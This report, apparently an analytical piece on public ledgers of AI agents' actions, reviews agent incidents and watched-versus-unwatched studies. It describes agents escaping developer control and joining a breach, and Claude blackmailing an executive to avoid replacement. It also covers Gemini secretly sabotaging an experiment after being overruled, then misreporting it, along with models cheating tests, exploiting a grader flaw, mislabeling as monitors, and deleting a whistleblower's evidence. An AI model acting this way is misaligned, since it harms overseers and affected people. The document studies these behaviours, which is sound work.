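Wiki histories don't show agents that never wrote anything on a public page. Bot Mutiny lists an incident in June in which an OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare portal. No volunteer could have seen this in a wiki's history, and Australia found out about it from an email.

The searchers were also looking mainly for OpenAI's agents. Swarmchasers started from posts by those agents, and Wikimedia's investigation concentrated on OpenAI too. Steptoe, a law firm, notes that agents also turned a public code repository into a message board during test runs at the AI Security Institute, most of which used Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. The long list of sites linked to OpenAI is therefore weak evidence that its agents behave worse than those of its competitors.

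### Hugging Face and the value of private logs

Investigators of the Hugging Face attack had much richer records, but the public could not read them. Hugging Face reconstructed the July 2026 intrusion from its own logs and recovered roughly 17,600 agent actions, according to Steptoe. It could record what the agents did on its computers without any help from OpenAI, but not what they had done before they arrived.

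OpenAI's records covered that part. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They accepted no payment from the company and focused on 7 to 13 July (METR, 2026). According to Willison's summary of their findings, OpenAI started the experiments on 8 July, launching tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a shared message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack.

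Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* had summarised OpenAI's original blog post as an account of a single agent that freed itself during a security test. Readers could not tell that hundreds of agents had been involved until OpenAI let outside reviewers examine its files. The reviewers could also read the agents' reasoning, including one agent's excitement at discovering the message board, whereas outsiders on DSEWiki could see only what the agents had posted.

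The investigators' review did not cover earlier incidents during training, a break-in at OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the quality of OpenAI's investigation. Other researchers can't repeat their work unless OpenAI invites them too, whereas anyone can download the wiki posts and dispute how Von Arx and her colleagues interpreted them.

The Hugging Face attack was detected faster. Willison writes that OpenAI discovered it on 19 July, which was at most 11 days after the experiments began. This is consistent with Seetharaman and Satter's report that it went undetected for more than a week.

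| Where the agents acted | Activity began | Someone noticed a problem | Someone publicly identified OpenAI's agents | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSEWiki | 24 May | 2 June | 4 September | Public posts and server logs |
| Chemistry class wiki | May | Not reported | By 9 September | Public edit history |
| Wikimedia's sites | By May | Outage in May | 5 October | Public edits and the foundation's investigation |
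| Hugging Face | 8 July or later | By 19 July | July | Private logs of the victim and OpenAI |

The table does not prove that private logs work better, because a break-in at a technology company attracts more attention than odd posts on an old website and would probably have been investigated sooner whatever kind of log existed. The more useful difference is who could investigate. Hugging Face had staff and detailed logs, while the chemistry teacher had neither and learned nothing from OpenAI, so only strangers with a list of suspicious phrases were likely to investigate that site.

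Courts may open some private records. Steptoe points out that in an American lawsuit, one party can require another to hand over relevant data, which could include the notes agents leave for each other. A non-profit has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, according to Bot Mutiny. A lawsuit could expose far more detail than a wiki does, but at first only to the people in the case, and only if the company has kept the files.

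### Disclosure and official responses

When the researchers published, OpenAI had not planned to tell the public about DSEWiki. Seetharaman and Satter report that officials kept the incident quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach, and that some investigators who wanted a wider inquiry met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It also said the wiki activity was unrelated to the breach and did not belong in a report on it. That is a fair reason to leave the activity out of that report, but it does not explain why OpenAI did not report it separately.

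OpenAI responded quickly to the public exposure. When it confirmed the incident on 5 September, it said it was "past time" to define standards for disclosing unexpected behaviour and promised a framework within weeks. OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, 12 days after the researchers' report, with six accounts of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, add that the company was introducing a process for employees to report safety issues internally.

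The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI decides which incidents meet its criteria and how much to reveal. Stan had earlier criticised the company for publishing general categories of risk, such as a model's tendency to evade oversight, while withholding specific cases. The six reports partly address that criticism, but outsiders kept finding activity that was new to the public, including the scraping of more than 50 organisations' websites and the edits on Wikimedia's wikis. Wikimedia wants companies to make their agents easy for website owners to identify, which would help volunteers more than a report written months later.

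It is too early to say whether exposure has deterred anyone. The posting on DSEWiki had ended before outsiders found it, and most of the activity they found afterwards also dates from before September. A fair test would compare similar agents before and after the publicity, using a search that does not rely on fingerprints the developer has read about. OpenAI briefly paused some training in August to add safety measures, but this was after the Hugging Face case and before the wiki report.

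US politicians used the incident to argue for compulsory reporting. Fortune reports that Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member, asked whether it proved that voluntary commitments were not enough. At a Senate hearing around the end of September, members of both parties raised the idea of making AI companies liable for damage their agents cause. Liability would penalize companies when such damage was exposed, but a site owner would still have to prove whose agents had caused it.

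OpenAI had signed an EU code of practice that sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but Constantin observes that a wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category well. The posts did little measurable damage to an almost unused site, but they showed that agents could coordinate outside their developer's control. Regulators might reasonably want to know about that before anyone suffers serious harm.

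## Experiments on whether being watched changes behaviour

An incident record shows only how people or agents behaved with an audience. An experiment comes closer to showing how they would behave without one, because the researchers choose who gets a warning. Criminologists have run such experiments on computer intruders, economists on public officials and, more recently, AI researchers on models.

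### Warnings on decoy computers

A honeypot is a decoy computer with no real users, which researchers connect to the internet to record what intruders do once they break in. In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014) used honeypots to test whether a warning deters intruders. Some intruders saw a legal warning as soon as they got in, and the others saw no warning.

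The first experiment recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers, and the second recorded 3,768 on 502. In both, intruders who saw the warning did not leave at once, and they came back as often as those who did not see it, but their visits were shorter. In the first experiment, the warning more than doubled the rate at which first visits ended. Criminologists call this *restrictive deterrence*, meaning that offenders continue but do less.

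Wilson, Maimon and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of a surveillance banner in an attacked computer system*, tested a notice closer to one that a ledger might display: "This system is under continuous surveillance. All user activity is being monitored and recorded." According to *A Surveillance Banner on Compromised Computer Systems Reduces Hackers’ Active Engagement* (2015), a summary by the University of Maryland research consortium START, 324 of 660 computers displayed the notice over seven months. Those computers had an average of 4.48 intrusions each, compared with 4.44 for the others.

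The notice had some effect on what intruders did once inside. Among those who stayed at least 50 seconds on a first visit, intruders who saw it were 8% less likely to type commands. On second visits to computers where nobody had typed anything before, 38% typed commands with the notice and 47% without. Where someone had already typed commands, 67% did so with the notice and 63% without, so it did not restrain intruders who had already started.

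Wilson and colleagues claim only "modest support" for deterrence. The comparisons are also weaker than they look, because they include only intruders who stayed for 50 seconds or who typed on the first visit. The experiment randomly assigned who saw the notice, but the intruders who remained in each group may have differed in other ways.

In *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers*, Testa, Maimon and colleagues (2017) found that a warning made intruders with ordinary access less likely to enter commands, but had no effect on those with administrator rights, who can do the most damage.

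Being watched may also encourage intruders to hide what they did. In *Evidence Based Cyber Security*, his slides on this research, Maimon describes a test on 190 decoy computers. Intruders tried to erase their tracks on 57% of the computers with no sign of surveillance, and on 78% of those with both a notice and visible monitoring software. Maimon calls this "2.67 times more likely", but that figure is a ratio of odds, and the share rose by a little over a third. Another comparison in the slides, between computers with and without a notice, found no significant difference. Gans and Holden's model predicts this kind of response when audits become more likely but the penalty is too small to stop the offence.

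The most suggestive result for a public ledger concerns who appears to be present. In a six-month experiment with 251 decoys, Maimon's team made it look as if different people were logged in:

| Who appeared to be logged in | Average intrusions per computer |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 18.48 |
| One ordinary user | 23.82 |
| Ten ordinary users | 26.72 |
| One administrator | 4.33 |
| Nine ordinary users and one administrator | 4.43 |

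An administrator can throw an intruder out, but ordinary users can't, and the presence of ten ordinary users did not discourage intruders. The slides do not show how much the decoy computers varied, and a few decoys with hundreds of visits can distort the average.

A more serious doubt about all of these experiments is whether many of the intruders were people. From June 2018 to June 2019, other researchers repeated the 2014 experiment on the same university's network and added a third group of computers that displayed meaningless Latin text of the same length as the warning. They recorded 3,795 intrusions on 410 computers. Neither text shortened visits by a statistically significant amount, and across all visits the Latin had a slightly larger estimated effect than the warning. In 95% of the visits nobody pressed a key, and the rest came from only 25 internet addresses.

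Most of the "intruders" were therefore simple scripts that guess passwords and check whether the computer looks useful. A long block of text can confuse such a script whatever the text means, which might explain the shorter visits in the earlier studies. This does not show that warnings fail on people, since so few people were there to read them. Unlike these scripts, AI agents can understand the warnings.

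### Auditors and villagers

Officials who handle public money are easier to study, because researchers know who they are and can measure how much went missing. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied just over 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads. Engineers dug into the finished roads to estimate the amount of material in them, then compared the likely cost with each village's accounts.

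Government auditors normally checked about 4% of village building projects. Before building began, Olken had some villages told that auditors would certainly check theirs. Missing spending fell by about eight percentage points, from roughly 28% of the cost. In other villages, he had many residents invited to the meetings where officials explain how the money was spent, and some residents also received anonymous comment forms. On average, this made little difference to missing spending.

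Inviting more villagers reduced the amount missing from wages but not from materials. A labourer knows what he was paid and loses money if the accounts are false, whereas a thin layer of gravel harms everyone slightly and takes an engineer to detect. Comment forms worked better when schools handed them out than when village officials did, because the officials could choose who received them. A public ledger of AI agents' actions would probably also reduce misconduct in payments more than in server commands.

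Even when an audit was certain, about a fifth of the spending still went missing. The auditors mostly found faulty paperwork, which is rarely enough for a prosecution, so an audit did not guarantee a penalty. Audited villages also gave more of the project's jobs to officials' relatives, which looks like displacement, similar to crypto thieves changing mixers when the first one became risky.

Olken's comparison does not completely separate monitoring by officials from monitoring by the public, because the auditors' findings were to be read out at a village meeting. Brazil's federal government also published the results of its audits, which checked how municipalities chosen by lottery had spent federal money. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared municipalities that had been audited before with those being audited for the first time. Corruption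 was 8% lower and legal action 20% more likely in the previously audited municipalities.

Olken's figure is a drop of eight percentage points from about 28, or nearly a third, in villages that knew an audit was coming. The Brazilian figure is a drop of 8 percent in places where an audit had already happened and another was possible but unlikely. Avis and colleagues estimate that most of their effect came from the fear of legal costs and only a little from the fear of losing votes. Publication by itself therefore seems to have had less effect than the threat of legal action.

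Community monitoring worked better in a later trial in Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia, Peru and Uganda. Slough, Rubenson and colleagues (2021), in *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management across Contexts*, introduced monitoring of shared resources such as forests and water in 400 communities and collected data in 347 others. Most of the 400 kept up regular monitoring for a year, and use of the resources fell modestly.

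Two features of the programme may explain the difference from Indonesia. It assigned monitoring to particular people, which avoids the volunteer's dilemma, and it served people who themselves depended on the forest or the water. Volunteers reading about strangers' agents would only occasionally depend on what those agents do.

### Models that suspect a test

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) reports the best-known comparison for AI models. Researchers put models in charge of a fictional company's email, where the models learned that an executive planned to replace them and found compromising information about that executive. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test.

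That gap is large, but the researchers did not assign the belief at random. Suspicion may have restrained the model. Or the model may have taken the story at face value from the start in some runs, and those may have been the runs in which it was most likely to act the story out, including the blackmail.

The follow-up a year later does not repeat the pattern. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, running each 20 times as a research agent at an AI company. In the scenario, the agent had objected to an experiment on welfare grounds and its supervisors had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of its 20 runs. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs in which it voiced suspicion of a test and in 4 of the 8 in which it did not. Sabotage was thus slightly more common when the model voiced suspicion, though Lynch and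 colleagues rightly call splits this small weak evidence.

The other eleven models acted covertly in only one of their 220 runs. Open interference was much more common. Nine of those models blocked or changed the experiment without permission in at least a quarter of their runs, but told the team. A log would record both kinds of interference, but would be most useful in the covert cases, where the agent's own report is misleading.

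Both studies relied partly on what models wrote about their suspicions, but a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The number of runs in which a model mentions a test will therefore become a less reliable measure of how often it suspects one.

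### Telling a model that it is being recorded

A cleaner design gives a model the same tasks with and without a notice. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, did this with programming tasks that nobody could solve honestly, because the visible tests contradicted the instructions. Any pass was a cheat by definition. Without a notice, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 22 of 60 such tasks by fitting its code to the faulty test. Ghosh then added one sentence to its instructions:

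| Sentence added | Cheats in 60 tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the whole transcript to check for cheating | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| "This session is recorded." | 6 |
| A rule against fitting code to particular tests | 1 |

All four reductions are statistically significant, and the model did as well as before on tasks it could solve honestly. Ghosh also tried the AI-reviewer notice on a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, but that model cheated only twice without the notice and once with it, which is too few to compare.

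The third notice seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing a ledger. It mentions no reader or penalty, yet it worked about as well as the promise of a reviewer. No published experiment appears to have told agents that their actions go into a *public* log. Such an experiment would be cheap to run, since Ghosh's comparison of the last three sentences cost $68.91 in model use.

It is less clear that the notices worked by deterrence. The plain rule contained no threat and did best, as it had in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, although the difference between one cheat and six on the same 60 tasks falls just short of statistical significance. Sonnet also cheated early, typically on its fourth turn and sometimes before running any test, rather than giving in after a long struggle. It may have assumed that the user wanted the tests to pass, and a notice about recording may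 have suggested otherwise.

When asked for a final report, the models also disclosed the cheat in all 55 cases from Ghosh's first full study. Sonnet and Opus 5.5 had not disclosed it in any of 52 cases without being asked. Gemini behaved similarly in the sabotage run that Lynch and colleagues describe most fully. It reported a routine success, then admitted the change when the supervisor asked specific questions about the run. Volunteers who find a suspicious ledger entry might therefore learn a good deal if the operator let them question the agent, although Gemini had left out the same facts when the request was general.

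Ghosh also tested whether cheating would move elsewhere, by offering Sonnet a second place to run commands and falsely describing it as unrecorded. None of the four remaining cases of cheating moved there, but with so few cases, the true rate of such moves could be as high as 60%.

Results from other tasks are less encouraging. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that telling agents someone would monitor their behaviour or thoughts generally reduced collusion between them, but only slightly. In one case, agents implicitly prompted to collude did so significantly more when told that their thoughts would be monitored.

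A notice can also change how a model writes without improving its behaviour. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, ran 100 debates among copies of GPT-5.2 on whether AI is conscious. The variety of the agents' vocabulary grew by 24% to 25% over a debate when they believed people were evaluating them, by 22% when they believed an AI system was, and by 18% when they had a human audience that was not evaluating them. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo conclude that human observers have a stronger effect than automated ones. The gap of two or three points is weak evidence for this, and Ghosh's results, with six cheats under a human reviewer and eight under an AI one, do not settle it either. Vocabulary hardly matters for misuse, but volunteers who judge agents by their style should expect it to shift when the agents know they have readers.

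### A hundred agents and a shared board

The agents in Ghosh's tests worked alone. In an experiment Clark describes in *Import AI 472*, Google DeepMind put 100 agents together, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, and gave them 71 mathematical problems. The agents had a public message board, private messages and a shared library where they could all see each accepted solution. Their instructions required genuine proofs and included a warning that "any attempt to bypass verification will be detected" and would earn no credit.

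After 57 minutes, when the group had solved 37 problems, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The method spread through the shared library, and 27 minutes later the group had "solved" the other 34. The agents fell into four groups:

| What the agent did | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Used the flaw | 9% |
| Hesitated, then used it | 5% |
| Refused and objected | 24% |
| Never learned of it | 62% |

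Of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw, 24 refused to use it. They warned others, posted on the public board, filed bug reports and proposed repairs. One stopped working in protest. The agents detected the cheating as it happened, but nobody acted on their reports in time. The organisers were not monitoring the feedback channel during the run, and the agents could not remove a false proof or penalise the agent that had submitted it.

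Some of the agents that changed their minds had seen false proofs enter the library and concluded that the warning was a bluff, and they were right about the grader. Others had repeatedly lost problems to cheating agents while working on honest proofs. Agents that were caught would have lost only the credit for the task, the same weak penalty that Gans and Holden identified in the Hugging Face attack.

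DeepMind did not run a comparison group without the warning, so the experiment cannot show how much cheating the warning prevented. It does show how a public record can undermine a warning. Every agent that read about an unpunished cheat in the library learned both how to cheat and that cheating worked, much as strangers learned from Nomad's first successful thief how to take money from the bridge. An agent ledger that displayed violations for weeks with no visible consequence could have the same effect on any agent able to read it.

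The DeepMind researchers conclude from the 24 objectors that agents could help police one another if they had shared channels and graduated sanctions. That would ease the shortage of human readers. But an AI monitor's verdict can depend on how the verdict will be used. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant". When Claude Mythos Preview read that this label would be used to train the refusal away, it gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When the training consequence was reversed, it was wrong 16.7% of the time.

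The researchers had chosen subjects that Claude models treat as morally important, and models from other companies made far fewer such errors. A stricter definition of the label also cut Mythos Preview's errors to 6.7%, mainly because it then declined to answer. Volunteers who use a model to screen a ledger should still ask it what happened without telling it who would be harmed by its answer.

An operator can also turn an AI monitor against the people it watches. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) had 16 models read a fictional company's messages and protect its profits. The chief executive then told them to delete an injured whistleblower's messages. The models complied in 105 of 160 runs, often reasoning explicitly that exposure would harm the company. Results varied widely between models. GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in all ten of its runs, while GPT 4.1 deleted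 the evidence in all of its runs.

### What exposure means to a person, an institution and a model

People fear exposure when it can lead to arrest, dismissal or disgrace. Most visitors to the decoy computers had little reason to expect any of these, and fear of exposure could not affect the automated scripts. A named contractor or employee would have more to lose, so the decoy studies probably understate how much a ledger could change the behaviour of people it can identify.

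Institutions are easier to reach because a village government or a municipality has an address, a budget and officials who will still be there when the auditor returns. Those officials can also learn from earlier audits. The Brazilian effect appeared at a later audit because the first one had changed what mayors expected. A company that operates agents resembles a municipality in these respects, so the audit studies are the best available guide to how operators might respond. They suggest that random official audits with legal consequences are the part of a ledger scheme most likely to change an operator's conduct. Public readers would add most where they are checking on their own money.

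A model ordinarily retains nothing between sessions, so it can't learn from being caught unless it has a stored memory or is trained further. A notice changes the text the model reads, and its effect may last only as long as the notice remains in that text and the model has no evidence that it is false. The operator usually writes that text. An honest operator can easily add "This session is recorded", but a fraudster will leave it out. A bank or website could instead display the notice to visiting agents, as the decoy computers did, though well-designed agents give less weight to website text than to their instructions.

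Good conduct under observation may not carry over to unobserved work. A model that avoids cheating because it understands that its user does not want it to should behave much the same when nobody is looking, but a model that avoids cheating because it has noticed signs of a check will stop behaving well when those signs are absent. The two look identical in a log. Developers' tests are full of such signs, and any system that told the agents using it about its ledger would be too.

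Telling the two apart requires records of work that the agent has reason to think nobody is recording. Ghosh's test of this kind used a supposedly unrecorded channel and produced four cases of cheating. A useful answer would require hundreds of cases, from several models, on tasks where cheating brings the agent or its operator a real gain.

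## What a public record exposes and how much can be hidden

Even one day's entries in a public ledger can expose an agent's user. Suppose a shopkeeper's agent runs four errands and the ledger shows every request it makes:

| Tool | What the agent sends | What a stranger learns |
|---|---|---|
| Maps | A route from the shopkeeper's home to a dialysis clinic | An address and an illness |
| Online shop | An order for kosher groceries | Probably a religion |
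| Email | A message to a divorce lawyer | A contact and a troubled marriage |
| Web search | Shop rents in Leeds from next March | A business plan |

The lawyer appears in the record too, without ever having used an agent.

In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) invented 1,000 people with 17 attributes each and had an agent use real tools to run four errands for each person. They then gave a language model the record of the tool calls, without the conversation, and asked it to guess the attributes.

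| What the model could see | Attributes guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| Only the list of attributes | 18.0% |
| Tool names and the order of calls | 14.5% |
| The same, plus the agent's requests | 27.7% |
| The full record of one errand | 26.3% |
| The full records of all four errands, linked | 32.8% |

On average, the model did only modestly better with the records than by guessing without them. It identified religion correctly half the time, though it would have guessed some of those correctly without any record. It recovered exact identifiers, such as names and phone numbers, in only 35 of 16,000 attempts, partly because Duan and colleagues kept identifiers out of the tasks. A real agent often has to give a name and address to get a parcel delivered. Running the model on all 4,000 records cost about $46, or roughly a cent each.

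Tool names alone did not help the model, but the websites an agent visits can reveal a lot about its user. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) looked only at which network addresses a research agent contacted and when. They recovered over 73% of the functional and domain knowledge in users' prompts and, over several sessions, up to 19 of 32 personal traits. Websites reveal more than tool names because they vary with what the user asks about, such as a kidney charity's site, while the label "web search" is the same for every user.

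Agents also send out more than their tasks require. *AgentLeak* (2026) tested five models and found that they passed sensitive data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios. The agents' internal logs contained even more. In over 65% of scenarios, sensitive data escaped through one of these routes while the answer shown to the user contained none.

A public ledger can also expose companies' secrets. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which published a collection of agent records for research, warns that such records can reveal proprietary logic. Its researchers used only invented tasks, filtered the records automatically and then inspected each one by hand. Nobody could inspect every record by hand in a ledger with millions of entries.

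### Removing the names

A few ordinary facts can single a person out in a record even after names are deleted. *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), by de Montjoye and colleagues, examined fifteen months of mobile phone locations for 1.5 million people. Four points, each giving the hour and the nearest antenna, were enough to single out 95% of them. Someone who knew four places a person had been, and when, could find the rest of that person's movements in the data.

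Making the data coarser does little to prevent re-identification. De Montjoye and colleagues found that the share of people who are unique in the data falls roughly as the tenth root of the resolution. Data ten times coarser would reduce that share by only about a fifth, and halving it would take data about a thousand times coarser. Including more people doesn't help much either. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* puts the risk at 22% or more, compared with the 5% that a United Nations data centre considers acceptable.

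*Expanding the attack surface* found people harder to identify from online grocery purchases than from location data, perhaps because the grocery data held about one purchase per person every two weeks, compared with some 50 location points a week. An agent that acts all day would add entries to its record at a rate closer to that of the location data.

Much of an agent's log is text, and language models have made it cheap to trace text to its writer. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) selected 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent to identify them. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, at $1 to $4 per person. People who link to their own profiles are probably easier to find than people who are trying to hide. The agent also identified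 9 of 33 scientists from interview transcripts that Anthropic had partly redacted, although Lermen and colleagues could not fully verify those matches.

Searches can be just as revealing. *openPDS* reports that 20 million search queries from about 650,000 users of the internet company AOL were potentially traceable because people search for their own names. An agent that looks up its user's reviews or unpaid fines would likewise put the user's name in the same record as the user's health questions.

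### Hashes that anyone can guess

An operator can publish hashes instead of entries, but anyone can hash a guess and see whether it matches. A ten-digit phone number has ten billion possible values, and by the figures in *MAC Address Anonymization for Crowd Counting* (2020), a single graphics card could try them all in less than two seconds.

Hashed names are even easier to recover. Australians use fewer than 400,000 surnames, and *Options for encoding names for data linking* (2018) reports recovering a hashed surname in a few seconds. Hagen, Weinert and colleagues (2020) compared three efficient ways to reverse hashed mobile numbers and concluded that messaging apps relying on such hashes to match users' contacts were severely broken.

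The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has warned companies for years that hashing data does not make it anonymous. Minimize Regret's *No, Hashing Still Doesn’t Make Your Data Anonymous* (2024) quotes the FTC's account of BetterHelp, an online counselling service that sent Facebook hashed email addresses. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp knew Facebook would undo the hashing, and that Facebook learned who was seeking counselling and targeted them with advertisements.

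A ledger entry such as "paid $500 to" followed by a phone number is equally easy to guess. A secret random value prevents this:

1. For each entry, the operator's program generates a new random number of 128 bits.
2. It hashes the entry and the random number together and publishes the result.
3. The operator stores the random number privately with the entry.
4. To prove what the entry said, the operator reveals both, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

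A guesser now has to find the random number as well as the entry. A million graphics cards would take nearly two quadrillion years to try every 128-bit value. The hash still commits the operator to the original entry.

Each entry needs its own random number. If the operator used one number for the whole log, revealing a single entry would let readers start guessing the others. Merkle proofs create a similar risk because a customer who checks one payment receives the hash of the neighbouring entry, which may concern somebody else. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not describe using such random numbers in the Agent Flight Recorder, so a reader who already knew most of an entry might be able to guess the rest from its hash.

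### Opening three entries out of a thousand

*Selective disclosure* means revealing chosen entries, with proof that they are genuine, while the rest stay hidden. The Flight Recorder does this with three levels of keys:

1. The operator keeps one master secret.
2. For each batch of entries, the program combines the master secret with the batch's identifier to calculate a batch key.
3. It combines the batch key with each entry's identifier to calculate an event key, and encrypts the entry with it.
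4. When an auditor asks about three entries, the operator hands over those three event keys.
5. The auditor decrypts the entries and checks them against their hashes.

Event keys are calculated from the batch key, and the calculation can't be reversed, so an auditor with three event keys cannot work out the batch key or open a fourth entry. But anyone who obtains the batch key can calculate every event key in the batch, which covers 100 entries by default. A court could order the operator to hand over the batch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore claim selective disclosure only for audits in which the operator cooperates. Smaller batches would expose fewer entries but require more anchors.

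An operator that chooses which entries to disclose will prefer flattering ones. The Flight Recorder limits this by leaving the tool's name and the time of each entry readable. An auditor can see that the agent used a deletion tool at 3 a.m. and ask for that entry. These details can also expose private information about users if a tool's name reveals its purpose, as the name of a pharmacy's ordering tool would.

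### Proving that an entry obeyed a rule

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Anna wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls differ in colour, without telling him which one is red. Ben holds them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Anna says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she would be right only half the time, so her chance of getting 20 rounds right by luck would be about one in a million. Ben is then convinced that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red.

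For a ledger, the statement to be proved might be that the operator knows an entry and a random number that together produce a published hash, and that the entry shows either a payment below $1,000 or a human approval. The operator's program turns this statement into equations and calculates a proof that it can solve them. The program uses hashes to generate the unpredictable challenges that a verifier would otherwise supply, so readers can check the proof later without contacting the operator. They never see the amount or the recipient.

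Such a proof is usually quick to check, but making one takes far more computation than checking the rule directly, because every step, including the hashing, has to be written into the equations. The amount of computation grows with the length of the entry and the complexity of the rule, so proving compliance with a spending limit takes much less than proving a claim about a long email. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave these proofs to future work and don't estimate how much computation they would need.

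The need to write each rule in advance may matter more than cost. A rule such as "below $1,000" is much easier to express in equations than "not a scam." A proof also covers only what is recorded in the entry, so a false amount below the limit would pass.

### Permanent records and the right to erasure

A permanent ledger conflicts with two rules in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). People have a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased, and organisations must delete such data once they no longer need it.

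The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which represents Europe's data protection authorities, issued draft advice on this conflict in April 2025 and adopted the final version on 7 July 2026. The *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) generally advise against storing personal data on a blockchain. They allow a public blockchain only if public access is necessary for at least one purpose of the processing. Organisations cannot use technical impossibility as an excuse for not deleting data, and those that have not planned for deletion may have to delete the whole chain. The operators of a volunteer ledger could argue that public scrutiny is its purpose, but they would still have to show that scrutiny requires the personal details.

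Destroying the key to encrypted personal data may not count as deleting the data. The European Data Protection Board still treats encrypted personal data as personal data. Destroying the key makes the data unreadable only until someone breaks the encryption, and it doesn't help if the key has already leaked. The board takes a similar view of hashes made with a secret random number, and advises against putting either encrypted personal data or these hashes on a blockchain.

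The EDPB is more favourable to a *perfectly hiding* commitment, which any possible entry could have produced, given the right random number. Once the operator deletes the entry and the number, no amount of computing can recover the entry from the commitment. But such a commitment cannot also be perfectly binding, so an operator with enough computing power could later claim to have committed to a different entry.

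Even this is not guaranteed to work. In its report on the public consultation, EDPB (2026) declined to recognise any specific cryptographic method as fully compliant or to exclude blockchain addresses from the definition of personal data. The test of anonymity may also change, since PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026) reports that separate draft guidelines on anonymisation address re-identification by inference. Public comment on that draft closed on 30 October 2026.

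The Flight Recorder's keys make it difficult to erase one person's data alone. Deleting an event key achieves nothing while the batch key exists, because the program can use the batch key to calculate the event key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say that the operator has to destroy or replace the batch key material, which affects everyone else's entries in the batch. By the same logic, the master secret could regenerate a deleted batch key. If each entry had an independent random key, the operator could erase one person's data alone but would have to store and protect millions of keys. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR.

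Readable entries are a harder problem than hashes because volunteers copy them, as Willison did with the posts from the German wiki. The EDPB expects organisations to plan for deleting copies that others hold, where erasure requires it, but nobody can recall the copies of a ledger that anyone can download.

### Noise changes what developers fix

Even when a ledger publishes statistics instead of entries, a total can expose someone if it covers few people or if readers can compare it with last week's. *Differential privacy* reduces this risk by adding random noise. Including or removing one person's record can then change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most *e*^epsilon, where epsilon is a number that sets the strength of the protection. An epsilon of 0.3 limits the factor to 1.35, which protects people well but requires a lot of noise. An epsilon of 2.4 allows a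 factor of 11 but gives much more accurate figures. The epsilons of overlapping statistics add up, so an auditor has to divide a limited total epsilon among them.

*Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a developer who knows how the auditor has divided the budget. The developer puts resources into reducing several kinds of harm but cares only about harm that the audit is likely to expose, so it neglects the harms measured by the noisiest statistics.

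In their worked example, three harms each start at size 1. Society considers harm A three times as important as B or C. The auditor has a total epsilon of 3 and a limited capacity for follow-up investigations.

| | Even division | Division favouring A |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon for A, B and C | 1, 1, 1 | 2.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
| Share of follow-up for A, B and C | 33%, 33%, 33% | 60%, 20%, 20% |
| Harm left in A | 0.84 | 0.69 |
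| Harm left in B and in C | 0.84 each | 0.95 each |
| Total harm, counting A three times | 4.19 | 3.97 |
| Observability gap | 3.31 | 2.74 |

The *observability gap* gives remaining harm more weight where the audit detects less of it. Favouring A reduces the gap by 17% but the weighted harm by only 5%, and it makes B and C worse. People harmed by B or C might reasonably object.

Burnat and Davidson prove that in a symmetric case with two harms, the developer's response to uneven visibility widens the gap if society cares at least as much about the less visible harm. This may not hold in other cases. In simulations, their method for choosing a better division reduced the gap by 5% to 14% when all harms mattered equally, and by 20% to 44% when some mattered more than others. They have not tested whether real developers respond this way, and their model leaves out developers that conceal harm.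 Still, the model suggests that a ledger of noisy statistics should not reveal exactly where its figures are weakest, although keeping this secret would make the figures harder for outsiders to interpret.

### How much readers need to see

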